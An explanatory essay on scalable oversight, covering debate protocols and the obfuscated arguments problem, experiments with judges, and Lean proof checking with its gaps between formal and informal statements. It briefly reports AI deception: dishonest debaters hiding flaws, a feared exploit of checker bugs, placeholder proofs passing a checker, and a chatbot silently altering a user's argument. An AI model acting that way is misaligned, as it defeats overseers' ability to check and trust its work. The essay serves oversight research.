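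*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls code from a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company uses a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program. This settles who was right about the library, but the judge still can't say how the program works.

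### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. In 2020 they reported a difficulty they couldn't fix, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer from steps that each looked plausible. The honest debater knew the argument contained a mistake, because the answer was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

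If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong and the judge has time to examine ten steps at random, the judge will miss the mistake 99 times out of 100. Some true conclusions need long arguments, so distrusting all of them wouldn't solve this. A dishonest critic can also insist that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or the critic is dishonest, nearly every step the judge examines looks right.

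For example, a fast test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to choose a range that contains a factor, but nobody has published a fast way to find factors this large. The theorem about perfect debaters avoids this difficulty by assuming that they have unlimited computing power.

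Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check by picking steps at random, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind. Factored cognition has the same difficulty. A helper may receive a question it can't answer, and the person at the top may not be able to tell a good set of questions from a bad one without going through the whole tree.

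### Asking for estimates instead of refutations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, acts as the critic, but it no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that sub-claim, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

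Suppose a false claim has ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that one of them must be false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither AI can find.

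Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win if it can answer all its own sub-claims and its argument is stable, which limits how quickly errors grow. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

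For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of these favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all of a hundred sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debate can still go wrong on a particular one. The bound on the estimator's computing contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims, and for ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion. The proof that a good estimator exists uses a procedure that has to consult the true answers, so developers couldn't run it and would have to hope that training found something as good. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability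 in the first version of the main theorem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol that works for each individual question. The critic, Bob, can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case its author, Alice, loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. In the drug example, if Alice is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can object.

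With five levels of sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a false claim. About 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time, and each needs one human judgement. Checking everything in a tree with 99 sub-claims at each step would take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and use their answers. If every step of an argument needs all 99 of its sub-claims, the sensitivity is 99, and reliable checking takes on the order of 9.5 billion judgements. To use the methods behind IP = PSPACE instead, the verifier would need something like the code that produces a person's judgements, which they consider implausible. Debate therefore saves the least work on tangled thoughts, where a small change in any part can reverse the conclusion.

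### Tests of debate

Experiments with real judges have produced modest gains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. On related topics their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When weaker AI models judged, debate sometimes improved their accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

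Many users of AI question a single model, with no opponent to correct it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that tested this arrangement with a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse questioning it alone than they did in debates. When a person took the model's place, many of the judges' errors occurred because that person obscured the relevant evidence.

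The favourable results may also exaggerate how well debate would work with a much larger mind. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of them come from experiments in which the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. A debater could help such a judge by quoting the right passage, but quoting isn't enough for a judge who has the whole text and can't follow it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four became less reliable as the stronger system improved.

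### A small program to trust

Mathematical proofs are usually very sensitive to error, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate only for the rest.

Formal proofs have become much quicker to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 working years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, AI produced the much longer formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

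People can rely on such proofs without reading them because Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which applies a fixed set of rules. For example, given proofs of A and of "A implies B", the kernel accepts B. It rejects any step that doesn't follow by the rules. The check is the same whether the step came from a mathematician, an AI system or a random guess. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore trust the reasoning in a file of 17 million lines.

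The kernel may contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving what its users wanted, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. One safeguard is to run the same proof through independent checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. A public collection now has 36. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, and volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

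### What a person still has to read

A checker establishes that a proof proves the statement in the file, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statement for the shorter version of the Riemann proof, or 24 with the list of axioms.

Those lines need careful reading. The Riemann hypothesis makes an exception for the zeta function's zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without that clause the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½. Another clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean's version of zeta is about −0.977 at 1. If it had been 0, a statement without this clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. According to Artificial Wasteland, the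 first formal statement left out this clause, and two mathematicians pointed out the danger.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice than one that makes it false, because no one can prove a false statement. If someone had restricted the Riemann hypothesis to numbers with a real part above 1, a short proof would have passed every checker, since mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no zeros there.

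Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two failures of this sort in attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. One automated system lacked the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders, which the checker accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed the proof but had to assume its two deepest ingredients, which they listed as assumptions where readers of the statement could see them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records a dispute about whether the formal statement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result matches the informal one.

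Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the argument that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a simple example. A user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The user had wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted its proof. The user might then have believed that Lean had confirmed the faulty argument.

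Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written version controls a function using four more derivatives than the result contains, while the Lean version needs five more and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different methods. Both versions aim to prove the same theorem, which Lean shows is correct. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, but they don't say that the proof is wrong.

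A mathematician who wants to comprehend the result may study the 166 written pages and come to understand an argument that no computer has checked, while the argument Lean checked remains unread. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to compare the translation with the original. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing in every case. People may still be able to resolve them in a particular paper, but the two manual comparisons took a great deal of time.

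### Plans without a formal statement

Many conclusions people might want from a larger mind can't be stated in twenty lines of Lean. Engineers can state precisely what it means for a bridge design to carry a 40-tonne lorry, given assumptions about the steel and the ground. But whether a town should build the bridge also depends on what residents value, what else they could do with the money and how traffic will change.

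A formal statement can leave out requirements because nobody thought of them. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined asking for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. People could test the program, or even prove that it solves every cube, but the proof wouldn't rule out that it also uses the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile phone signals. Li and colleagues give a more ordinary example, an AI agent that writes a social science paper. Its instructions may not forbid calculating hundreds of statistics and building the paper around the most surprising one.

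Park recommends that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that computers can check, but acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. Computer checking would leave people fewer claims to judge for themselves. For those, they would have to rely on division and debate, which work best when no single judgement decides the outcome.

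Suppose a plan succeeds only if a thousand separate judgements are all correct. Even if each judgement were very reliable, at least one would probably be wrong. A judge who follows the protocol of Li and colleagues would reject such a plan as too sensitive, which would usually be wise if humans had made the plan. But a larger mind might get all thousand judgements right, and people would then reject a good plan because they couldn't distinguish it from a bad one.
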